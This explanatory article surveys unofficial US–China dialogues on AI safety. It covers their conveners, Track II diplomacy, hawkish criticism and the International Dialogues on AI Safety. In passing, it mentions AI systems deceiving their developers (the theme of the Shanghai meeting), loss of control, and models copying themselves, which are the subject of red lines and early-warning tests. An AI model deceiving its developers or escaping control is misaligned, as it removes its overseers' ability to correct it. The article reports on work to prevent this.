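# Organizations that convene US–China AI safety dialogues, and how China hawks view them

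## What are unofficial US–China talks on AI, and why do they exist?

Unofficial US–China talks on artificial intelligence (AI) are meetings where American and Chinese experts discuss the technology's dangers, and what their governments might do about them, without speaking for those governments. Most participants are scholars, scientists, former officials and retired military officers, with a few from industry. They usually meet in private, and some return year after year. Nuclear scientists did something similar at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War. One of the earliest series on AI began in October 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, opened a dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two other important organizations are the Safe AI Forum, which brings scientists together in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and the Beijing-based Concordia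 AI, which works on AI safety and connects Chinese experts with foreign ones.

These small meetings are controversial in the United States. Critics who regard the Chinese state as an adversary suspect the talks lend respectability to its positions. Defenders answer that two rivals building the same dangerous technology need some way to talk to each other, whatever the state of official relations.

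### Track I, Track II and Track 1.5

Diplomats sort talks by "track", with Track I meaning official talks between governments. The first Track I talks between the US and China on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the American envoys raised Chinese misuse of the technology, while the Chinese side protested against American restrictions.

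Track II talks are unofficial talks between private experts who speak for themselves, even if they have close contacts in government. While the envoys were in Geneva, American and Chinese AI specialists were holding Track II talks in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the meeting as part of a continuing series among people with close government ties.

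Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials with private experts. The officials attend in an unofficial capacity, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*. For example, the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee hosted the third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Bush China Foundation's *Track 2 Diplomacy* describes the International Department as the Party's foreign affairs department. About 40 people attended, and the agenda covered AI, trade, healthcare and food security. According to a Chinese account, Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing*, all the government staff there were Chinese, and the Americans came from business and strategic circles. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)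 dates the series to 2023 and places it between formal diplomacy and unofficial exchange.

The labels "Track 1.5" and "Track II" are used loosely. Pacific Forum (2024), a think tank that ran a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons with China, acknowledges that people in the field often disagree about the definitions. Its main Chinese partner was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which it describes as affiliated with the People's Liberation Army. The same foundation co-convened an October 2025 meeting in Guizhou that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations calls "Track II" in *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*. The Aspen Institute's *The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue* describes a series whose Chinese partner is the Communist Party's central school for officials and which Xi Jinping explicitly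 endorsed. "Track II" therefore means that no serving official takes part in an official capacity, but it indicates little about how close participants are to their governments, and Chinese participants can be close to theirs.

### The Chatham House Rule

Closed meetings of this sort often follow the Chatham House Rule, named after a London think tank. It lets participants use the information they receive, but not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or anyone else present. For example, if a Tsinghua professor says that Beijing might accept a hotline for AI accidents, an American expert may tell a former colleague at the State Department that someone at the meeting thought so, but not that it was a Tsinghua professor or that one was there. Chatham House mentions going "off the record" when a meeting needs stricter terms, and some US–China dialogues do this.

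The Rule makes it safer for participants to depart from an official line, but it also means that outsiders, such as journalists and congressional staffers, cannot check who said what. Public claims that a dialogue changed thinking in Beijing nearly always come from participants, who have an interest in believing that their time was well spent. The main exception to this confidentiality is the consensus statements that participants in some dialogues sign and publish under their own names, though these record only what everyone could agree to.

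### What unofficial talks can do, and what they cannot

The clearest use of unofficial talks is to test an idea before any government has to take responsibility for it. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, gave an example in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Direct talks between the two militaries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials used Track II meetings to float ideas about how military contacts might resume, at what level and on which topics. They then took the results into official negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed at their 2023 summit to restart the contacts. Beran now has a stake in such dialogues as incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several. But she was describing how she used them while in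 government, so her account is stronger evidence than a convener's praise of its own meetings.

R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that private experts can look for overlap between the two countries' policies while both governments keep "total deniability". Officials can take up part of a promising idea and leave the rest, and no minister will have proposed the ideas that fail. He added that outsiders have time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies of every question, while people in government do not.

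Participants also speak more openly when they don't have to reach a public consensus, Samm Sacks told KPBS. Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, attended several Track II discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, valued the talks for their insight into how the other side might react in different scenarios. The meetings can also continue when governments stop speaking, since no foreign ministry has to announce that it has resumed contact.

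What these talks have achieved on AI is harder to judge. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in such talks, says that only years of quiet Track II work made possible the leaders' 2024 agreement that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is plausible that the talks helped, but his claim is much stronger than that. The two governments also had their own reasons to agree, and nobody can know whether they would have done so without the talks.

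Unofficial talks cannot bind anyone. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), produced that October, is between delegations of former officials and experts, so it places no obligations on either government. Official talks can also produce weak commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the meeting contained the pledge. Still, a president, unlike the participants in unofficial talks, can order his armed forces to keep such a promise.

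The value of the talks therefore depends on whether people in power listen. USIP advises participants to report what they learn to officials, and finds that dialogues succeed most when they have some connection to formal policy. Some Track II participants complained to KPBS in September 2026 that the Trump administration engaged with them less than its predecessors had. Kennedy said the talks can gain time and prepare new contacts, but do not make up for a lack of leadership.

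### Why AI became a subject for them

Unofficial talks exist partly because the United States and China are the two leading AI powers. An arrangement on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) that left out either country would fail to cover a large share of its development.

Some of the dangers could also affect both countries. One is misuse. A terrorist group could use a powerful model from either country to attack computer networks or help design a biological weapon. Edelman said that Chinese interlocutors had themselves raised the combination of AI and biology. Another danger is accidents, especially military ones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in VOA's report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and a wrong recommendation in a crisis over Taiwan would be a problem for both countries.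 The third is loss of control, in which an advanced system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. If that happened in a laboratory in one country, distance would do little to protect people in the other.

Edelman describes the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue as resting on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. The two governments also rank the dangers differently. According to KPBS, Washington tends to worry about cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, while Beijing tends to worry about the stability of its regime and its dependence on foreign hardware. On the Chinese side, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying used the 2026 Munich Security Conference to urge cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

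Official contact has been patchy. In August 2024, a Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, pointed to a second round of the Geneva talks, but the Biden administration never held one. The governments next held an AI dialogue in September 2026, under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That left a gap of more than two years. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS). It predates the official talks and continued through the pause in them.

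Unofficial talks also exist because much of the expertise in AI sits outside government. Private companies and universities developed modern AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and kept the knowledge to themselves. Unofficial talks should be good at including these outside experts, but for years they were not. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, observed that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or people from industry. They argued that scientists would steer the discussion toward safety tests and technical fixes and make it less political. Sun works at Tsinghua CISS and so belongs to the foreign policy field that supplied many of the participants. Whether scientists do make a dialogue less political is among the points on which critics of the talks disagree most.

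### China hawks and cooperation advocates

China hawks see the Chinese state as an adversary that the United States should outcompete and constrain, and they doubt it will keep its commitments. Cooperation advocates think the two countries should work together on AI risks despite their rivalry.

Hawkishness toward China is bipartisan in Washington. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, traces it to Chinese espionage (including the theft of records from the federal government's personnel office), stolen intellectual property, the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and disputes over the South China Sea and the origins of COVID-19. In January 2023 the House of Representatives set up a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which gave hawks a formal body in Congress. Kuntz considers the most committed hawks close to paranoid and complains that they seldom explain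 what they fear from a China equipped with AI, but her account of their reasoning is still useful. She says they accept that AI carries risks but rank the risk of losing to China above the others. Someone with that view will therefore ask whether a safety measure slows America more than it slows China.

Hawks disagree about whether to talk. Some oppose all contact because they expect Beijing to use meetings to gather information, gain prestige or stall. Others accept official talks on narrow subjects, provided that Washington makes no concessions in return. Bessent has put the second position into practice. In a New York speech, he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, but also promised a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Days later he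 defended tight limits on chip exports and said American laboratories had to keep their lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that is not hawkish, rejects any deal in which Washington eases chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, a position many hawks could accept.

Advocates of cooperation also differ in their arguments. *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, by Tsinghua CISS researchers Sun and Liu (2024), argues that the two countries' strengths complement each other, with China ahead in data and the United States in computing power and algorithms, and that as leaders in the field they have a duty to cooperate. A hawk would interpret this as a request for American chips. Former American officials have made an argument better suited to hawks. They claim that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported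 in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, though a hawk can reply that China learns from the talks too.

### The united front, and where Chinese institutions stand

Many hawkish objections rely on the concept of the "united front," the Chinese Communist Party's term for its work of winning over people and groups outside the Party, at home and abroad. The term dates to the 1920s, when the Party allied itself with the Nationalists. Today the Party has a United Front Work Department, and the most visible forum for united front work is the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory assembly with many members from outside the Party. Abroad, the Party reaches out to Chinese communities and influential foreigners. Much of this is done openly, through invitations, conferences, honorary titles and dinners. The Party hopes that influential outsiders will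 speak well of Beijing's positions, or at least stop opposing them.

Contact with a Chinese institution can overlap with united front work, though it is not united front work in itself. On the eve of the Track 1.5 dialogue of August 2026, the American delegates met Wang Huning, who chairs the Consultative Conference and sits on the Party's top decision-making committee. China Daily (2026) reported that the American side agreed that both countries should build a "constructive US-China relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that also appears in the Chinese report of the dialogue itself. The delegates may have said exactly that, and courtesy calls are routine in diplomacy, but it is easy to see why such a report would trouble a hawk.

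The suspicion reflects a real difference between the two systems. China's leading universities are public, and their presidents work under the leadership of Party committees. Private companies can make money for their owners and argue with regulators, but the law requires them to accommodate Party organizations, and a 2017 law requires every organization and citizen to assist intelligence work. Associations must register with the authorities, and many answer to a sponsoring state or Party body. Some think tanks belong to a ministry or the army.

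Chinese scholars are subject to the Party, but they don't simply repeat what it tells them to say. They disagree with each other, criticize particular policies and bring their own ideas, within changing limits that they know well. Americans in these talks also have ties to their government. Many used to work for it, and a Pentagon agency paid for nearly all of the Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue. But an American participant can attack the president's China policy in a newspaper and keep her job, while a Chinese participant who attacked Xi's policy that way would be taking a serious risk.

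This closeness is a large part of the attraction for conveners, the organizations that set the agenda and invite the guests. Zhuang's *China-US relations* reports that when scholars under Yu Tiejun of Peking University went to Washington to revive academic exchanges and back-channel diplomacy, China's ambassador praised such visits, and a senior foreign ministry official later received an American delegation in Beijing. A Chinese expert without official contacts might speak with complete freedom but affect nothing, while one with good contacts can take an American idea to the people who decide. That expert can just as easily present the officials' position as his own opinion. Under the Chatham House Rule, outsiders have almost no way to tell which happened.

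## Which organizations convene the talks?

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. Kimmel doesn't name them, and because "the West" includes Europe, some may involve no Americans. He gives the number while discussing the two years since the US and Chinese governments met in Geneva, so it's unclear whether it includes older dialogues.

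Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives a fuller explanation of an earlier count, which drew on a database of Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues between China and Western countries. Concordia found eight dialogues since 2022 that focused on AI, only two of which dealt mainly with frontier AI safety. It seems to have counted each series once, however often it met, since it described IDAIS as one dialogue that had held two meetings. It left out the many talks where AI is one item among several. Concordia estimated that the United States and China alone had more than 40 dialogues of all kinds.

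A rise from eight to 12 in a little over two years would be substantial if Concordia counted the same way both times. There is little doubt that the number rose, since *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) also notes an increase in Track II dialogues. Concordia has a separate post, *The State of China-Western Track 1.5 and 2 Dialogues on AI*, which is on the reading list for *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse.

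The table covers nine sets of meetings with enough public information to compare. It doesn't reconstruct Concordia's 12. Some of the nine are general talks that include AI, and two are side events at conferences.

| Convener | Chinese partner | First year | Subject | Participants | Publishes | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum (IDAIS) | Beijing Academy of AI closely involved | 2023 | Extreme AI risks | Mainly scientists | Consensus statements | Five sessions by 2026 |
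| Brookings | Tsinghua CISS | 2019 | AI and national security | Security experts, former officials | Glossary, interim report | July 2026 |
| Unidentified (met in Thailand) | Unidentified | AI added about 2018 | Military AI | Former officials, retired officers | Unknown | May 2024 |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group | Tsinghua CISS | 2024 | AI and international security | Chinese and European experts | Summary | Talks in 2025, summary in June 2026 |
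| Shaikh Group, a private mediation group | Experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions | 2023 | AI safety, company practice | Western AI companies, Chinese experts | Nothing known | October 2023 |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | China-U.S. Green Fund | Before 2023 | Digital trade, AI, chips | Former officials, scholars, business people | Agreements, with delegates' names in 2023 | October 2025 |
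| Asia Society | Communist Party's International Department | 2023 | General relations, including AI | Chinese officials, American business people and strategists | Short notices | August 2026 |
| Concordia AI (forum in Shanghai) | Concordia is itself Chinese | 2025 or earlier | Frontier AI safety | Scientists, policy experts | Summaries | July 2026 |
| AI Safety Connect | None known | 2025 | AI risk management | Ministers, scientists, industry | Some findings | February 2026 |

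The Asia Society, Brookings and Concordia series all showed signs of activity in the second half of 2026, and AI Safety Connect planned to meet again around the UN General Assembly. The European series with Tsinghua looks finished, since its conveners described four dialogues over two years and then published a summary. It is less clear whether the Thailand and Geneva talks have lapsed, because both were private from the start and a lack of news is weak evidence that they ended. Samm Sacks also had several Track II discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, which suggests that more talks are taking place than any public list would show.

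### Scientists' meetings

IDAIS is the main series of talks between scientists. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* contrasts its technical focus with the policy focus of the Brookings talks. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, is closely involved in IDAIS (*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*). Some of the academy's senior figures have expressed concern about extreme risks from AI.

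Scientists are well placed to judge whether a danger is technically plausible and how to test for it. Diplomats can agree that no AI system should be able to copy itself without permission, but they need researchers to define copying and design an experiment that would detect the ability before a company releases the model.

These meetings also include people whom other dialogues tend to miss. Concordia's 2024 survey found the same shortage of scientists and industry people that Xu and Sun described, as well as few specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity. This gap matters because retired diplomats and generals can agree that AI-designed pathogens are a shared danger without knowing which safeguards would stop them.

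Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argued that scientists' exchanges can continue alongside geopolitical rivalry, and cited the March 2024 meeting in Beijing as evidence. The meeting shows that scientists from rival countries can agree on a text, but not whether officials then use it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that Track II statements informed official negotiations, including those from the scientists' meetings at Ditchley in England and in Beijing. "Informed" could mean anything from a diplomat reading a statement to a government adopting part of it.

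Organizers have tried to learn from older dialogues. In October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting, Guest, Aird and Heide compiled *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), a handbook for people running such events. They drew on research into comparable past events, the Track II diplomacy literature and their own experience.

### Security experts' meetings

Dialogues between security experts, many of them former officials, usually cover weapons, crises and military accidents. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have held the longest documented series of this kind on AI, with nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024). Participants said in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that both sides had deliberately kept a low profile, partly to help the two governments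 gain the confidence to discuss AI directly.

Less is known about the series that met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop did not name the convener. It interviewed two American participants before the meeting, on condition that it publish nothing until the meeting was over. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who stayed anonymous. The series seems to be separate from the Brookings one, because a participant first suggested AI as a topic around 2018, the year before Brookings and Tsinghua began theirs.

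When Shanahan joined, around 2020, the group was working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He said the two sides meant different things by "lethal autonomous weapon" and realized it only once they had put their definitions in writing. Even ordinary words caused trouble, since the Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system".

The Americans also wanted to get past general principles, so the group acted out scenarios. In one, a weapon from one of two invented countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The government responsible says it never intended the attack and the algorithm went wrong. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this in a tense relationship. The claim would be credible only if the military had already done a lot of work on safety standards and on being open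 about its technology. The former official called this an eye-opener for the Chinese, who realized they would have to discuss details. That is one American's view, and no Chinese participant has publicly confirmed it.

The group then turned to standards for testing military AI. Part of the draft covered what should happen after an accident. Neither country would let the other lead an investigation into its armed forces. The former official gave the example of China refusing entry to America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The group therefore sought standards that would give each side some reason to trust the other's investigation, and some assurance that a faulty weapon would stay out of use until its owner had fixed it. The Americans hoped to finalize the proposals in Thailand. They had met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them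 again afterwards. The next subject would be the use of generative AI to design chemical and biological weapons.

The mood was sometimes unfriendly. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75%. When the Americans were shocked at a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether that would mean one dead American. The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking.

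The former official assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, but didn't mind, because an intelligence report would get the American message to Beijing faster. That is a fair point, but the same report could also include details about the Americans, including their disagreements and their contacts at the Pentagon, and a hawk would worry more about that.

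The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and Tsinghua CISS also held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). Concordia's count covers the West as a whole, so it could include a series like this. Tsinghua has therefore taken part in at least two security dialogues, as well as the company talks in Geneva. This overlap means participants can easily carry ideas from one meeting to the next. But Western participants in different dialogues may hear much the same Chinese view several times and mistake it for independent confirmation.

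### Talks with AI companies

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, three companies that build large AI models, had joined closed meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The newspaper said the Shaikh Group, a private organization that mostly mediates in Middle Eastern conflicts, had convened the meetings. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions.

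Company staff know how their laboratories test models, what the tests miss and what a new safeguard would cost. They can also change their practices without waiting for a treaty. If two developers agreed on a good test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents, each could start using it the next month.

The Geneva meetings were poorly suited to that kind of bargain because they brought Western companies together with Chinese academics and policy experts. A Tsinghua professor may understand the science well and advise the government, but can't commit a Chinese developer to running a test. Talks between the companies themselves would fix this, but the companies are direct competitors, and American firms would have to be careful about revealing anything of commercial or military value.

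Kimmel suggests involving the companies more openly, by having Washington invite public comments before official AI talks, as it did in 2026 for a planned US–China Board of Trade. The government could ask which safety practices industry already supports and which would work less well without the other country. Officials would get technical advice but still make the decisions.

### Trade talks and general dialogues

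AI also comes up in dialogues about the wider relationship. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund run one on the digital economy. Its sixth round, held in Suzhou in December 2023, is unusually well documented because the committee published the agreed text and the names of all 13 Chinese and seven American delegates. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the Americans, who included a banker, consultants and a Stanford scholar. Two of the Chinese delegates held senior posts in the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Neither delegation included anyone from a leading AI developer.

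Dialogues like this can address commercial questions that scientists' meetings mostly avoid. The delegates proposed a regularly updated glossary of AI terms in both languages, and reviews to check models for unacceptable risks. They also proposed "green lanes" in which companies from both countries could develop AI together, starting with healthcare, climate change and non-sensitive business uses.

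Parts of the text would alarm a hawk. In the green-lane proposal, the delegates recommended that the two governments avoid national-security export restrictions on AI chips. This may apply only to chips for the approved uses, but the wording is broad, and relief from chip controls is one of Beijing's main demands. The delegates also recommended that the two countries share their approaches to regulation, which on its face is a poor trade for the United States. China's contribution would include its rules on generative AI and its watermarking standards, while America's would include information about how developers build cutting-edge models.

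The Americans, for their part, wanted China to commit to ending exit bans and detentions of foreign business people. The document presents this as the view of the American team alone, while the line on chips is a joint recommendation. One text from 2023 can't show that these dialogues generally favour China, but hawks have a reasonable case against this one.

The Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue has more senior Chinese participants and covers more subjects. According to the Asia Society, the minister in charge of the Party's International Department led a delegation of Party and government officials at a January 2024 meeting. They discussed geopolitics, economics, technology and cultural exchanges. This format gives Americans access to people with authority, but with so many subjects, AI can get only a small share of the time, and few participants are likely to know it well.

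### Side events at conferences

Holding a dialogue alongside a conference is cheap because the participants are already in town. The most important conference in China is the World AI Conference, which takes place in Shanghai every July. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described it as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues, with strong political backing. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference, and Xi Jinping attended for the first time in 2026.

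Concordia runs its own safety forum there. The speakers in 2026 included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. They discussed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Public panels like these let newcomers meet and show an outside audience which dangers Chinese experts will discuss openly. But they are a bad place to speak candidly, and this forum is part of an event that the Chinese leadership uses to promote the country's AI.

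AI Safety Connect holds gatherings twice a year, at the international AI summits and around the UN General Assembly. It began in Paris in 2025 and met in New Delhi in February 2026. Its founder, Nicolas Miailhe, said there that safety discussions needed to happen more often than once a year, and that the group also runs trust-building exercises behind closed doors. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) lists the speakers on the group's main policy panel, who included ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the head of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. None represented China. AI Safety Connect is therefore marginal to US–China talks, and more useful for giving other countries a voice.

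### Where participants and former negotiators disagree

Kimmel polled participants in unofficial (Track II) talks and former American negotiators with China who had served under Obama, Trump or Biden. Both groups rated 12 possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue on how valuable each would be and how likely the governments were to make progress on it. They broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the Track II participants were more optimistic on nearly every topic. The former negotiators gave a better than even chance of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software.

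The negotiators have reasons to be pessimistic. In 2015 Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets, but the agreement soon broke down. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon, the American defence secretary tried to use an emergency phone line between the two militaries, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. That failure is a reason to expect little from a hotline for AI accidents.

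The Track II participants may know something the negotiators don't, since they have spent more time recently with Chinese AI experts. They also chose to attend these meetings, which people who thought them hopeless would not have done. The topics that rank highest when the two groups' scores for value and feasibility are combined include chemical and biological threats, safeguards on models that could help create them, and the dangers from terrorists and other non-state groups. The two governments' interests mostly align on these topics, but discussing them requires biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists, who were largely missing from the talks according to Concordia's 2024 survey.

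## How does the Safe AI Forum run the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

The Safe AI Forum is a small American non-profit best known for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists called the first meeting in October 2023. Two of the people who helped organize it, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, founded the Forum soon afterward, and it has run the series since.

### The four scientists

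The founders of IDAIS were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Zhang was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu before becoming founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

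They wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI, inform talks between governments and lay the groundwork for cooperation to prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Bengio told Meaghan Tobin, who covered the third meeting for the New York Times, that Cold War talks between American and Soviet scientists had set the precedent.

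The four mainly brought standing. Yao would probably get an answer if he wrote to the head of a Chinese laboratory, while a young policy researcher might not, because founders of many of China's top technology companies took his course at Tsinghua. Having two founders from each side also made it harder to dismiss the series as a Western project with Chinese guests, or the reverse.

### From a FAR.AI project to a separate charity

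FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches how to make AI systems trustworthy, did much of the practical work for the first meeting. Heide was then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he studied Chinese AI policy and technical progress. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists him as the meeting's press contact, with a FAR.AI email address.

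Heide co-wrote the 2023 handbook for organizers of safety dialogues with Guest and one other colleague. IDAIS closely matches the events the handbook was mainly written for, which are about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and have mostly technical participants from American and Chinese institutions, with no official government representatives.

Heide and McGurk founded the Forum in late 2023, according to Ntchito's *Safe AI Forum (SAIF)*, a job-board listing. It began as a "fiscally sponsored" project of FAR.AI. In fiscal sponsorship, a new project operates under an established charity's legal status, so it can start work without waiting for its own. Donors give to the sponsor, which holds the money, handles the accounts and remains legally responsible for the project. The Forum was therefore legally part of FAR.AI when it hosted its first two meetings, in Beijing and Venice.

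Some accounts date the Safe AI Forum's independence from FAR.AI to the second half of 2024, and others to 2025. The separation probably began in 2024, but 2025 is the better date for independence. FAR.AI announced that the transfer was complete in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), published on 1 May. The two teams had started the transfer only after the Forum obtained 501(c)(3) status, the American tax status for charities. FAR.AI's profiles of *Fynn Heide* and *Conor McGurk* also give 2025. SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), a contributor page for a Singapore conference, still described the Forum as fiscally sponsored on 26 April 2025, though conference biographies are often out of date.

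FAR.AI and the Forum remain close. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity and signed the statements from the first four meetings.

Heide is the Forum's executive director. Before working at the Centre for the Governance of AI, he researched Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Trivium China and Sinolytics. McGurk, the managing director, led an engineering team at Meta and worked as a consultant at Deloitte. FAR.AI also profiles two policy researchers, *Saad Siddiqui* and *Isabella Duan*, and the head of events, *Lilian Hughes*. Siddiqui has a master's degree from Tsinghua and worked at the consultancy Bain. Duan co-founded a laboratory on existential risk at the University of Chicago. Hughes produced events for the Alan Turing Institute in Britain.

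None of the five profiles mentions a job in the American government or military. The Forum differs in this from the security dialogues, where retired officials and generals do much of the talking. Its staff know China and AI policy well but rely on others for access to officials.

### The five meetings

| Meeting | Dates | Venue | Partners | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park | CHAI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | The case for global coordination on AI risks |
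| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 6–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute | How to enforce the red lines |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Not published | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deceptive AI systems and loss of control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups |

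The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, according to IDAIS, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, and a press release CHAI issued that month. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, mistakenly put it at Bletchley Park, probably because the British government held its AI Safety Summit there at the start of November, just after the scientists released their statement on 31 October. The IDAIS website wrongly gives that release date as the date of the meeting. The dates in the table come from the ITU report, and they fit CHAI's remark that the scientists had met "earlier this month".

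The Venice dates also vary, with IDAIS giving 5–8 September and FAR.AI giving 6–8 September. Both describe a three-day event, so the 5th was probably for arrivals.

At the first meeting, at Ditchley, the scientists agreed that governments should define red lines. At the second, in Beijing, they proposed what the lines should be, and at the third, in Venice, they discussed how to stop developers from crossing them. The Shanghai meeting focused on one danger from the Beijing list, AI systems that deceive their developers.

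The London meeting focused on a more immediate danger. Participants warned that small groups, or even individuals, would soon be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. This was a shrewd choice of topic for a dialogue between rivals, because such threats also ranked high in Kimmel's poll. Loss of control, which had dominated in Beijing and Shanghai, received only a brief mention at the end of the London statement.

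Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reports that five meetings had been held as of 27 May 2026. The Chinese-language notice includes the full London statement in Chinese and English and a photograph of all four founders together. No record of a later meeting was found.

### How a meeting runs

The Venice meeting is a good example because both FAR.AI and the organizers of IDAIS described its schedule.

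The scientists and governance experts first met among themselves. According to IDAIS's press release, *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), they spent the first day on the nature of AI risks and ways to counter them. Sessions covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. An early-warning threshold is a level of ability at which a model may be nearing a red line, so its developer must test it more strictly. For example, if the red line were a model copying itself to another computer unaided, stricter tests could begin once it managed most of the steps.

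The group then turned these discussions into a consensus statement. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes the first half of the event as focused on developing the text. Several of the session topics appear in the statement. The early-warning thresholds became part of a proposed system of safety checks, and the discussion of verification led to a proposal to fund research on it.

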